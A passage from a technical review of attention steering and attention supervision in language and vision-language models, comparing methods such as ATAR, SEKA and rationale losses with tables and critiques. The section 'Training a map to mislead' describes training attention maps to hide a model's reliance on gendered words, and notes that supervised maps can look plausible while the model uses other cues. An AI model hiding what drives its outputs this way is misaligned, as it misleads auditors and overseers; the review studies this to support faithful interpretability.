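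None of these tasks needs much reasoning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) came a little closer to testing reasoning in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*. They had the model pick out the key evidence for a question, then steered its attention to that evidence. This improved Llama-3-70B's performance on questions about a supplied text by an average of 7.95%.

### Linking a rule's name to its contents

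*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applied attention reweighting to logic problems. The prompt numbers every rule, as in "Rule14: If something is round then it is red", and includes two worked examples that cite rules by number. To get from "Gary is round" to "Gary is red", the model has to retrieve the text of Rule14, which may be far back in the prompt.

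Attention-Aware Intervention (AAI) changes the scores between a rule's name and the text of the rules. It sets the scores for all other rules to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, and adds a bias to the scores for the named rule:

bias = c × median(S) + b

Here S is the set of scores in that head, and the defaults are c = 1 and b = 0. The median adapts the bias to each head's usual range of scores. However, the formula does not ensure that the median is positive, and in a head where it is negative, the bias would lower the score it is meant to raise.

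Nguyen and colleagues chose heads by the shape of their attention pattern. They marked every attention weight above 0.04, then counted how often a token attended strongly to one position and the next token attended strongly to the next position. A head scores highly if each token attends to itself or if the head copies a phrase word by word. Between 7% and 20% of heads scored above the cutoff, and a head could do so without ever attending to a rule.

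The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved without and with AAI.

| Model | ProofWriter (600 problems) | ProntoQA (500) | Logical Deduction (300) | FOLIO (204) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.7 → 82.5 | 99.2 → 99.4 | 88.0 → 89.7 | 69.6 → 71.1 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 65.0 → 67.5 | 92.6 → 93.0 | 51.3 → 54.3 | 64.2 → 64.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 76.3 → 76.3 | 99.4 → 99.0 | 91.7 → 92.3 | 70.6 → 72.1 |

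Steering improved most results, but only slightly. The largest gain is 17 more problems solved out of 600, and both FOLIO gains are three problems. With a shorter prompt format, OLMo-2 solved four fewer ProntoQA problems when steered. The prompt format mattered more than steering. Without steering, Qwen3-32B solved 74.7% of the Logical Deduction problems with the short format and 88.0% with the full one.

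In the two 32-billion-parameter models, steering the selected heads beat the baseline, but so did steering every head or steering heads with a quite different attention pattern. The selected heads gave more consistent gains across the other models.

How AAI produces its gains is also unclear, because Nguyen and colleagues applied it only while the model read the prompt, not while it wrote its reasoning. In the prompt, each rule's number comes before its text, and a token can't attend to later tokens, so the extra attention may act mainly on the rule numbers in the worked examples.

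### Steering back to the question and the plan

ATAR, the method in *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025), changes which text it emphasises as the reasoning proceeds. The model writes one step of a plan, carries it out, and then writes the next step. ATAR emphasises the original question while the model writes a step, and both the question and the step while the model carries it out.

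ATAR steers more strongly when the model is less confident. It multiplies a base strength by the average of 1/p over a step's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A single low-probability token can therefore make the steering much stronger. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.1, compared with 1.1 if all three are at 0.9.

The researchers tested six models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on six benchmarks. The largest gain, 15.39 points, came from Llama-3.2-3B on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 35.1% with an ordinary chain of thought to 50.5%. The best competing method reached 41.3%. Part of ATAR's gain comes from its plan-and-act format, so it is more informative to compare ATAR with the same format without steering. The results of that comparison for Llama-3.1-8B are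 below.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | ATAR format, no steering | Fixed steering to the question | Full ATAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| AQuA | 50.8 | 53.2 | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| MATH-500 | 43.4 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| StrategyQA | 70.2 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 73.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 49.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 58.5 |

Full ATAR gains 2 to 6 points over the format alone. Fixed steering lowers accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, by 5 points.

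These numbers look like good evidence for attention steering, but ATAR's default version doesn't edit attention. It uses a method that Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, describe as a simulation of attention steering. The method runs the model once with the marked text and once with placeholder tokens instead, then combines the final scores for each possible next token:

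new score = ω × (score with the text) + (1 − ω) × (score without it)

With ω = 1.5, a token that scores 2 with the question and 1 without it gets a score of 2.5. This amplifies the marked text's whole effect on the output, whether that effect passes through one head, many heads or the MLP layers. The main gains show that amplifying the question and the current step helps, but not that the model had attended too little to either.

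Zhang, Tian and Zhang tested ATAR with PASTA instead of this method, on three benchmarks with an older LLaMA model. Accuracy was 26.5% on AQuA, 60.4% on StrategyQA and 33.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, 2 to 3 points above an ordinary chain of thought. On BIG-Bench Hard, a prompt that tells the model to reread the question scored 33.6%. They did not test the ATAR format without steering, so the format might account for all of the gain.

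### A target from program analysis

The logic and planning studies take their targets from the prompt's layout. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) instead calculates which parts of a program determine its output. It uses obfuscated Java code, which behaves like the original but has meaningless names, useless statements or a scrambled structure. The model has to say whether a claim about the program's output is true.

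The CodeSteer method traces forward from the inputs to find every statement that depends on them, and backward from the output to find every statement that affects it. The statements in both sets form the target. In a program that computes a binomial coefficient, the target includes the lines that multiply and divide the running result but leaves out variables that never affect the output.

CodeSteer turns the target into a share pⱼ for each token, multiplies each attention weight by (pⱼ + ε)^β, and then rescales the weights as PASTA does. Here ε is a small constant and β sets the strength. This again amounts to adding a bias to each attention score, in this case β log(pⱼ + ε). CodeSteer steers about a quarter of the heads in each of several late layers, choosing those that already attend most to the target. It acts only while the model writes, the opposite of AAI.

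Rong and colleagues also tried putting the target in the prompt and telling the model to focus on it. The table shows first-attempt accuracy on one of their two benchmarks, HumanEval-X.

| Model | Original code | Obfuscated | Obfuscated, target in prompt | Obfuscated, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5 | 64.0 | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 77.7 | 68.3 | 65.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.6 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 93.5 |
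| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.3 | 80.2 | 68.0 | 87.3 |

On the other benchmark, steering recovered between 28% and 81% of the lost accuracy, but the prompt did just as well for DeepSeek-6.7B. The results on both benchmarks are the best evidence among the reasoning studies that reweighting can do something a prompt with the same information doesn't. They are weaker evidence about the choice of heads, because Rong and colleagues didn't steer random heads towards the same target.

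With steering, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points when the obfuscation swapped the two branches of a condition or rewrote a sum in an equivalent but awkward form. One would expect this, because the difficulty in these cases is working out what a single expression means, and knowing which statements matter doesn't help with that.

Steering also changed how the models reasoned. Rong and colleagues labelled the explanations Qwen2.5-7B gave for a sample of problems it always got right. With steering, the share that went through the program step by step rose from 71% to 87%, and the share with an invented or unsupported step rose from 24% to 29%. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from the model working more explicitly, much as it did with the COMPASS vectors in mathematics, rather than from reading the marked lines better.

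### Selected heads, all heads or keys

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which applies to every head in every layer without selecting among them. It steers a head only when the head's attention mass on the marked text is below a target, usually 0.10. The bias is log(target / current mass). A head that gives the marked text 0.05 gets a bias of log 2, which raises the text's weight to 0.095 after rescaling. A head that already gives it 0.30 is left unchanged, whereas PASTA would raise the weight to 0.98.

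On HotpotQA, with the supporting facts marked, SpotLight raised the share of exactly correct answers from 54% to 59% in Llama 3.1 8B, while PASTA left it at 54%. In Mistral 7B, both methods raised it from 36% to 38%. SpotLight steers all heads, which ruined LLaMA-7B's JSON answers when done with PASTA. Strength may explain the difference, because PASTA multiplies the marked text's relative weight by 100 in every head it steers, while SpotLight often changes it much less. Selecting heads and limiting the strength may be two ways to avoid the same damage, but comparing SpotLight with PASTA can't separate their effects because the methods differ in both.

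SEKA edits keys instead of scores. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, gave a model the same passages with relevant and irrelevant questions and found the directions in each head's keys associated with relevance. In simplified form, SEKA replaces a marked token's key k with k + gPk, where P picks out those directions and g sets the strength. The score becomes:

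q·(k + gPk) / √d = q·k / √d + g(q·Pk) / √d

The second term is a bias on the score, and it depends on the query. Fast attention software never stores the full table of attention weights. This makes PASTA slow to run, but the software works normally with the edited keys that SEKA uses. In one test, SEKA added 0.03 seconds per example and PASTA added 1.03.

SEKA steers only heads whose keys move a lot when the question becomes relevant. Li and colleagues tested this filter by replacing P with a random projection, with and without the filter. On the pronoun task, Qwen3-4B scored 93.1 unsteered, 90.4 with random projections in the selected heads and 42.0 with them in all heads, so the filter limited the damage. On the changed-facts task, Qwen3-14B did better with random projections in all heads (95.3) than in the selected heads (86.3), and both scores were far above the unsteered 37.6. Random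 projections can work because they keep part of the original key on average, so they tend to amplify whatever attention score a token already had.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* selects heads by disabling each one on 300 fact-checking examples and keeping the 100 that, when disabled, change the model's uncertainty most. A head can rank highly on this measure without attending to the evidence.

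### Too much steering, wrong spans and better prompts

Steering too strongly can make a model ignore the rest of the prompt. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3-8B to sound sad and asked it how it defines art. With SpotLight's target at 0.2, the model gave a sad answer about art, but at 0.4 it described its sadness without mentioning art. The problem was worse when Venkateswaran and Contractor used PASTA to steer Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards an instruction to refuse harmful requests, because both models also refused every harmless request.

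Marking the wrong text, or too much of it, can also cause harm. Li and colleagues gave models 30 passages, one of which held the answer. Models usually find the answer less often when it is in the middle, and highlighting roughly the middle 20 passages with SEKA reversed this. Highlighting all 30 sometimes made models find answers in the middle slightly less often. ATAR has a related risk because it emphasises plan steps written by the model, which may be wrong. In the ATAR paper's review of 300 failures, bad plans accounted for 6.5%, or about 20 cases, which is too few to tell whether steering made them worse.

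A better prompt can sometimes match the gains from steering. LLaMA-7B handled asterisks poorly, but newer models evidently interpret them as emphasis. Qwen3-14B named the right occupation 85.2% of the time with a plain prompt, 90.9% with asterisks around the key sentence, 90.3% with SEKA and 88.5% with PASTA. With Qwen3-30B, telling the model to reread the question beat ATAR on two of the six benchmarks. Steering did much better on the changed-facts task, where asterisks raised Qwen3-14B's score only from 37.6 to 45.5, while SEKA raised it to 98.9.

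### What a changed answer says about attention

The changed-facts result is strong evidence that attention can influence an answer. The new fact was already in the prompt, and raising its attention scores was enough to make the model favor it almost every time. The marked tokens must therefore have carried information that the later layers could use.

Successful steering doesn't show that the model's ordinary attention weights explained its ordinary answers. A model might answer from what it learned in training while some of its heads attend to the new fact without affecting the answer. Steering could still make the model use the fact, so the experiment would succeed even though the original attention map was misleading.

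A strong edit can also put a head in a state it would never reach by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised this objection to alternative attention weights in 2019. In the example above, PASTA takes most of the cue's extra weight from the first token, so the answer may change partly because an idle head has become active.

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the cue's influence from its attention weight. Their method, V-Steer, scales the value vectors of the marked tokens without changing the attention calculation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting system and user instructions, and strengthened the system instruction's values while weakening the user instruction's. The model obeyed the system instruction 83.5% of the time, up from 6.8%.

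To test faithfulness, researchers would have to start from the unsteered attention weights, make small changes to them one example at a time, and check whether the cues that already had the most attention also had the most effect on the answer. The reweighting studies instead report average performance before and after steering, which can rise whether or not the cues with the most attention had the most effect.

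## Training experiments with human-marked words in text

Attention supervision changes a model's parameters, unlike attention reweighting. It trains the model both to predict a label and to attend to the words annotators highlighted. The highlights are available only during training, so the trained model has to find the important words in new texts. Most of these experiments use fairly short texts and classifiers with 160 million parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

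### The rationale loss

The training loss has two parts:

L = L_task + λ L_att(a, r)

L_task penalises wrong labels. L_att measures how far the attention weights a are from the rationale mask r, which is 1 for highlighted words and 0 for all others. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty. BERT usually classifies a text from the final vector of a special token at the start, so researchers tend to supervise the weights that heads use when processing that token.

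Attention weights sum to 1, but a mask with several marked words sums to more. Researchers often divide the mask by the number of marked words, which gives a target d that also sums to 1. If an annotator marks the last two words of "The plot is painfully dull", the mask is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the target is 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5. Three common penalties are:

squared error = Σᵢ (aᵢ − dᵢ)²

binary cross-entropy = −Σᵢ [rᵢ log aᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) log(1 − aᵢ)]

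KL divergence = Σᵢ dᵢ log(dᵢ / aᵢ)

The table gives their values for three attention maps of this sentence.

| Weights on "The", "plot", "is", "painfully", "dull" | Squared error | Binary cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.46 | 4.75 | 1.26 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01, 0.80 | 0.34 | 5.03 | 1.72 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |

The second map puts 0.81 of its attention on the marked words, up from 0.30 in the first, but almost all of that goes to "dull". The map scores better on squared error but worse on binary cross-entropy and KL divergence, because their logarithms heavily penalise the tiny weight on "painfully". Binary cross-entropy can't reach zero, since two weights that sum to 1 can't both be 1. KL divergence depends only on the weights of the marked words, so the head can spread the rest of its attention in any way.

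None of the formulas includes the value vectors, so a model can minimize the penalty while the marked words contribute little to the head's output.

Training can bring attention closer to human highlights without using those highlights. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks with a penalty that only encourages attention to concentrate on fewer words. This also brought the attention maps closer to the human annotations on all three of their datasets.

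### Small gains on sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on SNLI, a large dataset for this task, learn to guess the label partly from the hypothesis alone, because its wording often reveals it.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, tried to correct this with e-SNLI, a version of the dataset in which crowdworkers highlighted the important words and wrote short explanations. In one pair, the premise describes a dog swimming towards a camera and the hypothesis describes a dog sleeping in his bed. The important words are "dog", "swims" and "sleeping".

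Stacey and colleagues applied the squared-error penalty to heads in BERT's final layer. Their target combined the highlights with the words used in the written explanations, though highlights alone did nearly as well. They supervised each of the 12 heads in turn and ranked them by the resulting accuracy. Supervising the top three together worked best. The table shows average accuracy over 25 training runs.

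| Test set | No supervision | Three heads supervised |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI-hard (a model that sees only the hypothesis fails) | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MultiNLI, matched (a different dataset) | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 |
| HANS (common grammatical shortcuts fail) | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI (deliberately difficult examples) | 31.81 | 31.41 |

The first four gains are small but statistically significant. The gain on HANS is significant only before correcting for the number of tests, and there is no gain on ANLI. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, supervision raised SNLI accuracy by only 0.10 points.

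Supervision changed attention much more than it changed accuracy. The share of the final layer's attention on the premise and the separator after it rose from 22.9% without supervision to 50.9% with all 12 heads supervised. The penalty did not apply to the layer below, but the premise's share of attention there also rose, from 31.1% to 54.2%. Supervising only three final-layer heads had the same effect on that layer.

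A control by Stacey and colleagues suggests that the choice of words matters. They shuffled the target among the words of the premise and, separately, among those of the hypothesis, which kept the premise's share of the target the same but marked the wrong words. The model then scored 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on SNLI-hard, below the model with no supervision, so pushing attention towards the premise is not enough to produce the gain.

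The same e-SNLI annotations made classification worse when Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues used them to supervise attention in their recurrent networks, even though the attention maps matched the highlights better. They attribute this to the annotation instructions, which led annotators to leave out words that the two sentences share, though a model may need those words to compare the sentences.

### Six datasets and four models

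Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) ran the broadest test, in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, which process text in both directions, and Pythia and GPT-Neo, which process it from left to right. Each model has between 110 and 160 million parameters. The six datasets covered argument detection, film reviews, hate speech, e-SNLI, and two tests of detecting whether a sentence contains a certain kind of phrase or name. Some datasets had several versions, which made 14 tasks in total. For each task and model, they did three training runs with attention supervision and three without.

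They supervised the last layer with binary cross-entropy. They then divided the F1 score with supervision by the F1 score without it, so a ratio of 1.10 means a 10% improvement. These are the average ratios for the tasks where people marked reasons.

| Task | BERT | ModernBERT | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, same topics as in training | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Arguments, new topics | 1.14 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
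| Film reviews | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hate speech, words that any annotator marked | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Hate speech, words that all annotators marked | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The most encouraging result is on new topics, where supervision raised BERT's F1 score from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.82 it reached on familiar topics. The task is to tell whether a sentence makes an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage, and a classifier can easily learn the vocabulary of its training topics instead of what arguments look like. None of the other three models improved on new topics, so this is evidence about one model on one task.

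ModernBERT's 22% gain on hate speech was from a low baseline. Supervision raised its F1 score from 0.50 to about 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT scored without supervision. The penalty may have partly made up for poor training, since Kamp and colleagues mostly used default settings. They also used the same penalty weight, λ, in every run, so tuning it might have helped some of the other models.

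Supervision improved the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations of task and model. The 95% confidence interval for the score ratio lay wholly above 1 in 11 combinations and wholly below 1 in six. With only three runs each, these intervals are rough. Stacey and colleagues' gain on SNLI corresponds to a ratio of 1.004, which is too small an effect to detect with three runs, so the e-SNLI result for BERT doesn't contradict theirs.

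### Sufficient rationales

Kamp and colleagues also asked whether one can predict from a rationale how much it will help. They used sufficiency, a standard measure of how well the marked words support the label on their own:

sufficiency = p(label | full text) − p(label | marked words only)

If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.85 on the marked words alone, the sufficiency score is 0.05, and the marked words are nearly enough for the prediction. If the second probability is 0.40, the score is 0.50, and the rest of the text matters a lot. Despite its name, a lower sufficiency score means a more sufficient rationale. The score is negative when the rest of the text lowers the probability of the correct label. In one film review, the model was more confident with only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than with the full text.

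Kamp and colleagues found little sign that rationales with low scores are the most useful in training, though one would expect this because they contain most of what the model needs. Across the six datasets, the correlation between the average score and the gain from supervision was −0.49 for BERT. This is the expected direction, but with only six data points such a correlation could easily arise by chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed a weak correlation or none.

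The models often classified individual texts with high scores better than those with low scores, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers conclude that sufficiency describes how the marked words interact with their context more than how informative the words are. Part of the pattern follows from how the score is calculated. In a task with two labels, a score can be above 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, and so classifies it correctly. A score can be below −0.5 only if the model gets the full text wrong.

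One comparison did go as expected. On hate speech, rationales with every word that any annotator marked scored lower than those with only the words all annotators marked, yet they helped at least as much in all four models, so leaving out disputed words may discard useful information.

Kamp and colleagues also remeasured sufficiency in BERT and Pythia after supervision. The scores moved further from zero or became more variable, whereas they should have moved towards zero if training had taught the models to rely on the marked words.

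### One supervised head for hate speech

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) took a narrower approach, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They trained a single attention head in BERT's middle layers to match the words annotators had marked, using a squared-error penalty. Their data came from HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 English posts that annotators labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. The penalty applied only to offensive and hateful posts with marked words.

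The first two rows below are the published results that Eilertsen and colleagues compared SRA with. The last row is their own BERT model with λ set to zero. The match column scores the overlap between the words the model attends to most and the human rationale, from 0 to 1. The last three columns measure fairness towards identity groups mentioned in posts. They score how well the model tells toxic posts from normal ones when both mention a group, avoids false alarms on normal posts that mention one, and catches toxic posts that mention one. In these columns, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

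| Model | Accuracy | Match | Both mention a group | False alarms | Catching toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, published | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT with earlier attention supervision, published | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| SRA | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |
| SRA with no penalty | 0.684 | 0.019 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.817 |

Supervision clearly improved how well attention matched the rationales but did little for accuracy, which ranged from 0.674 to 0.700 with no steady trend as the researchers varied the penalty's strength. SRA does worse than published BERT on one fairness measure and much better on another, which Eilertsen and colleagues describe as a trade-off. But their own model without the penalty has nearly the same fairness scores, so most of the difference from published BERT probably comes from how they trained or evaluated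 the model.

The results on explanations are mixed too. Comprehensiveness, a companion to sufficiency, measures how far the model's confidence falls when researchers delete the words the explanation picks out. It was 0.417 for SRA and 0.447 for published BERT, so the words SRA highlighted were, if anything, slightly less important to the prediction. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013. In a post that compared refugees to rabid foxes, the supervised head moved its attention to the words annotators had marked, and the probability of "hate speech" rose from 7% to 39%, but the model still chose the wrong label, "offensive".

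The choice of head to supervise made little difference. The researchers supervised each of the layer's 12 heads in turn, and every head's match with the human map was between 0.53 and 0.55, with similar classification scores. If any head can learn to produce the human map, we can infer little from the map about what that head contributes to the answer. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) uses the same design with words that experts marked for their moral content.

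### Better-looking maps and what they show

Crowdworkers preferred explanations from a model trained on human rationales in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019). They saw film reviews in which that model and an ordinary attention model had each highlighted three sentences. They judged that the rationale-trained model's highlights supported the label better in 43% of reviews, that the ordinary model's did in 20%, and that the two were equal in the rest. In the few reviews that both models got wrong, the rationale-trained model tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the ordinary model more often highlighted sentences that pointed to the right one. The rationale-trained model's highlights could be worse than confusing ones in these cases, because they make a mistake look well supported.

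*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) tested both the plausibility and the faithfulness of attention. Its recurrent model predicted how one person or thing in a sentence regards or affects another. For "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the ordinary model attended mostly to "Medicare", while the model trained with a KL penalty attended to "hurt".

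On two small datasets, supervision raised accuracy or F1 by about 5 to 8 points, more than in most of the BERT experiments. Just 100 rationales gave a gain of about 2.5 points. To measure faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence, then recorded where that word ranked by attention.

On GFBF, a dataset about good and bad effects, the most influential word in correctly classified sentences had an average rank of 8.5 before supervision and 2.0 after it. The trained map was therefore more plausible and more faithful. On MPQA, a dataset of opinions in news articles, crowdworkers preferred the trained map 35% of the time and the untrained one 18% of the time. But the most influential word had an average rank of 17 in the trained map, and the words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, more than the 50% expected from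 a random ranking.

Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations explain the difference. GFBF rationales average fewer than two words, while MPQA rationales average more than four and include words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". This explanation is plausible but untested, and it seems to conflict with Kamp and colleagues' finding that broader rationales helped more. But the two studies measured different things, and a broad rationale might improve accuracy while making the map less faithful.

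Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether supervision makes a transformer rely more on the marked words. They supervised the top layer's average attention in a sentiment classifier, then estimated each word's importance with methods not used in training. The table shows how well each method's ranking picks out the marked words, where 50 is chance.

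| Measure of importance | No supervision | Attention supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 |
| Attention combined across layers | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| ALTI (contributions traced through all layers) | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| DecompX (the same, including the final classifier) | 58.5 | 58.4 |

The supervised map changed a great deal, but the other measures stayed almost the same, apart from a modest rise in ALTI. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model reduced the penalty in the top layer while the lower layers kept using the same words. This is possible because the lower layers mix information across positions before it reaches the top layer.

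Supervision still helped on some new texts. It raised the F1 score on one set of film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, partly because fewer training runs turned out badly. So even a real gain in accuracy isn't good evidence that the model has started to rely on the marked words.

Ferreira and colleagues could make their model rely more on the marked words by supervising a measure that covers all layers and requiring the penalty to stay very low. The measures they did not train also moved towards the marked words. But the F1 score on the original task fell from 94.4 to 91.1, perhaps because human rationales may leave out words that a classifier needs, or because a strict penalty may be hard to satisfy while learning the task.

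### Training a map to mislead

The same kind of penalty can hide what a model uses. To move attention off chosen words, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, added this term to the loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the attention mass on the forbidden words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when those words get half of the attention and 0.01 when they get 1%.

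One task was to tell from a short biography whether someone is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that words such as "Ms." and "he" became useful clues. An LSTM with access to these words was 96.4% accurate and gave them 50% of its attention. When trained with a penalty on attention to these words, it gave them less than 0.01% and was 96.7% accurate. Models trained without the gendered words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model must still have been using them.

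Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each model. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. They also rated how well the highlights captured the reasons for the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The ordinary model scored 3.00 and the penalised model scored 2.67.

The models kept using the forbidden words in at least two ways. One is that an LSTM can copy information from them to neighbouring words before the attention layer. In a task that involved identifying gender from pronouns, the penalised LSTM was still more than 99% accurate with its attention on the pronouns set to exactly zero after training.

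A simpler model with no such copying made the pronouns' vectors much longer instead. It gave the pronouns only 0.8% of its attention, down from 99.2%, and was still 99.2% accurate. With that little attention, a vector would have to be 124 times as long to contribute as much as before, though a smaller increase may have been enough. When the researchers set the pronouns' attention to zero, accuracy fell to about 50%, which confirms that the model was still using information from the pronouns despite their tiny attention weights.

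The method didn't always work. When each input was a film review plus an irrelevant sentence, and every word of the review was forbidden, the two smaller models lost accuracy, with the LSTM falling from 76.9% to 61.0%. BERT's accuracy barely changed, from 90.8% to 90.2%, even when the penalty applied to whichever head attended most to the review. Larger models may well have more ways to satisfy a penalty on attention without changing which words they use.

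### A trained map as evidence

An attention map is evidence that a model uses certain words only if the map would probably look different when the model doesn't use them. Suppose, in an invented example, that 60% of models that rely on the marked words have maps that match them, compared with 10% of models that don't. Models that rely on the words are then six times as likely to have a matching map. If attention supervision raises these figures to 98% and 90%, they are only about 1.1 times as likely to have one. Results from the SRA heads and Ferreira's top layer suggest that supervision can push the real figures in this direction.

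Ordinary attention supervision is less worrying than the deceptive kind, because Pruthi's penalty discouraged attention to words needed for the prediction, while a rationale loss encourages attention to words that are probably useful. In the GFBF experiment, the attention map also became more faithful. But the loss rewards attention that matches the human annotations, whether or not the model uses the annotated words.

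Researchers can still test a model after optimising its attention map. Zhong and colleagues masked words after training and found that their method had worked on one dataset and failed on the other. An auditor could likewise change "Ms." to "Mr." in a biography and see whether the model predicts a different occupation.

Such tests need a comparison model trained without human-marked words, because attention often does poorly on them even without that training. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted the most attended word from each text in five datasets. In their ordinary models, this changed the predicted class only 5–8% of the time, depending on the attention formula. Ranking words by attention multiplied by its gradient raised the rate to 8–12%. A model trained on human-marked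 words that scores 8% might therefore be no more faithful than one trained without them.

Deleting words also can't show whether their effect passes through the supervised head. The tests stop being independent evidence if researchers also train models on them or repeatedly pick the model that scores best on them.

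## Training experiments that supervise selected heads during reasoning

Researchers usually supervise a text classifier's attention at a single position. A model that writes out its reasoning attends to its input again at every token. To supervise its attention, researchers have to choose which heads to train, at which tokens, and towards what target.

The best tests of these choices use vision-language models, in which an encoder turns image patches into vectors. The language model treats these vectors as extra tokens, called visual tokens, and its ordinary attention heads can attend to them. The annotated cue is usually a box around an object, which researchers can compare with an area of the same size elsewhere in the image. The results concern finding details in pictures, though, and training may have a different effect on heads used to follow a written argument.

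### Finding heads that attend to the evidence

Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, covered every stage from finding heads to training them, using a method called Localization-Head Alignment (LHA). Their main model, Qwen3.5-4B, typically writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. A 4K photograph gives the model about 8,100 visual tokens, and a question about the colour of a kite may depend on only a handful of them. The test set has 1,396 multiple-choice questions about small details, taken from V*, HR-Bench 4K and TreeBench.

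The researchers first checked whether the encoder preserves the details by encoding the whole image but giving the language model only the visual tokens inside the annotated box. On 524 questions, the model scored 60.7% with these tokens, 60.1% with all the tokens, and 38.0% with tokens from an equal area elsewhere. They conclude that the encoder keeps the evidence and that the main difficulty is selecting it from the other tokens. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less so. If the other tokens were the main obstacle, removing them should have raised accuracy well above 60.1%. Removing them raised accuracy by 4.5 points on TreeBench but lowered it by 6.3 points on V*, where the model seems to need some of the surroundings.

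Only eight of the model's layers use ordinary attention, with 16 heads each. The other layers compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. Wang and colleagues ranked the 128 ordinary heads on 96 questions with annotated boxes, using images that appear in none of the tests:

head score = log(share in the box) − log(average share in two equal boxes elsewhere)

A share here is a fraction of the head's attention to the image, excluding its attention to text. The method adapts retrieval-head scoring and doesn't use the model's answers. A separate ranking based on V* had a rank correlation of 0.80 with this one, and six heads were in the top eight of both.

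Disabling the top four heads lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 60.3%, while disabling four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 73.5%. The difference between the two conditions is 13.2 points (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 15.5). Some of the drop with the top four heads disabled probably comes from responses that never finished. The average response grew from 4,678 to 11,471 tokens, and 327 responses reached the length limit, compared with 24 when the random heads were disabled.

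Another test avoids this problem by making the model pick an option without reasoning. The researchers chose eight heads using half of the V* questions and tested them on the other half. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8%, while disabling random heads from the same layers made no difference. The model therefore needs the chosen heads to answer well.

### Choosing the tokens to supervise

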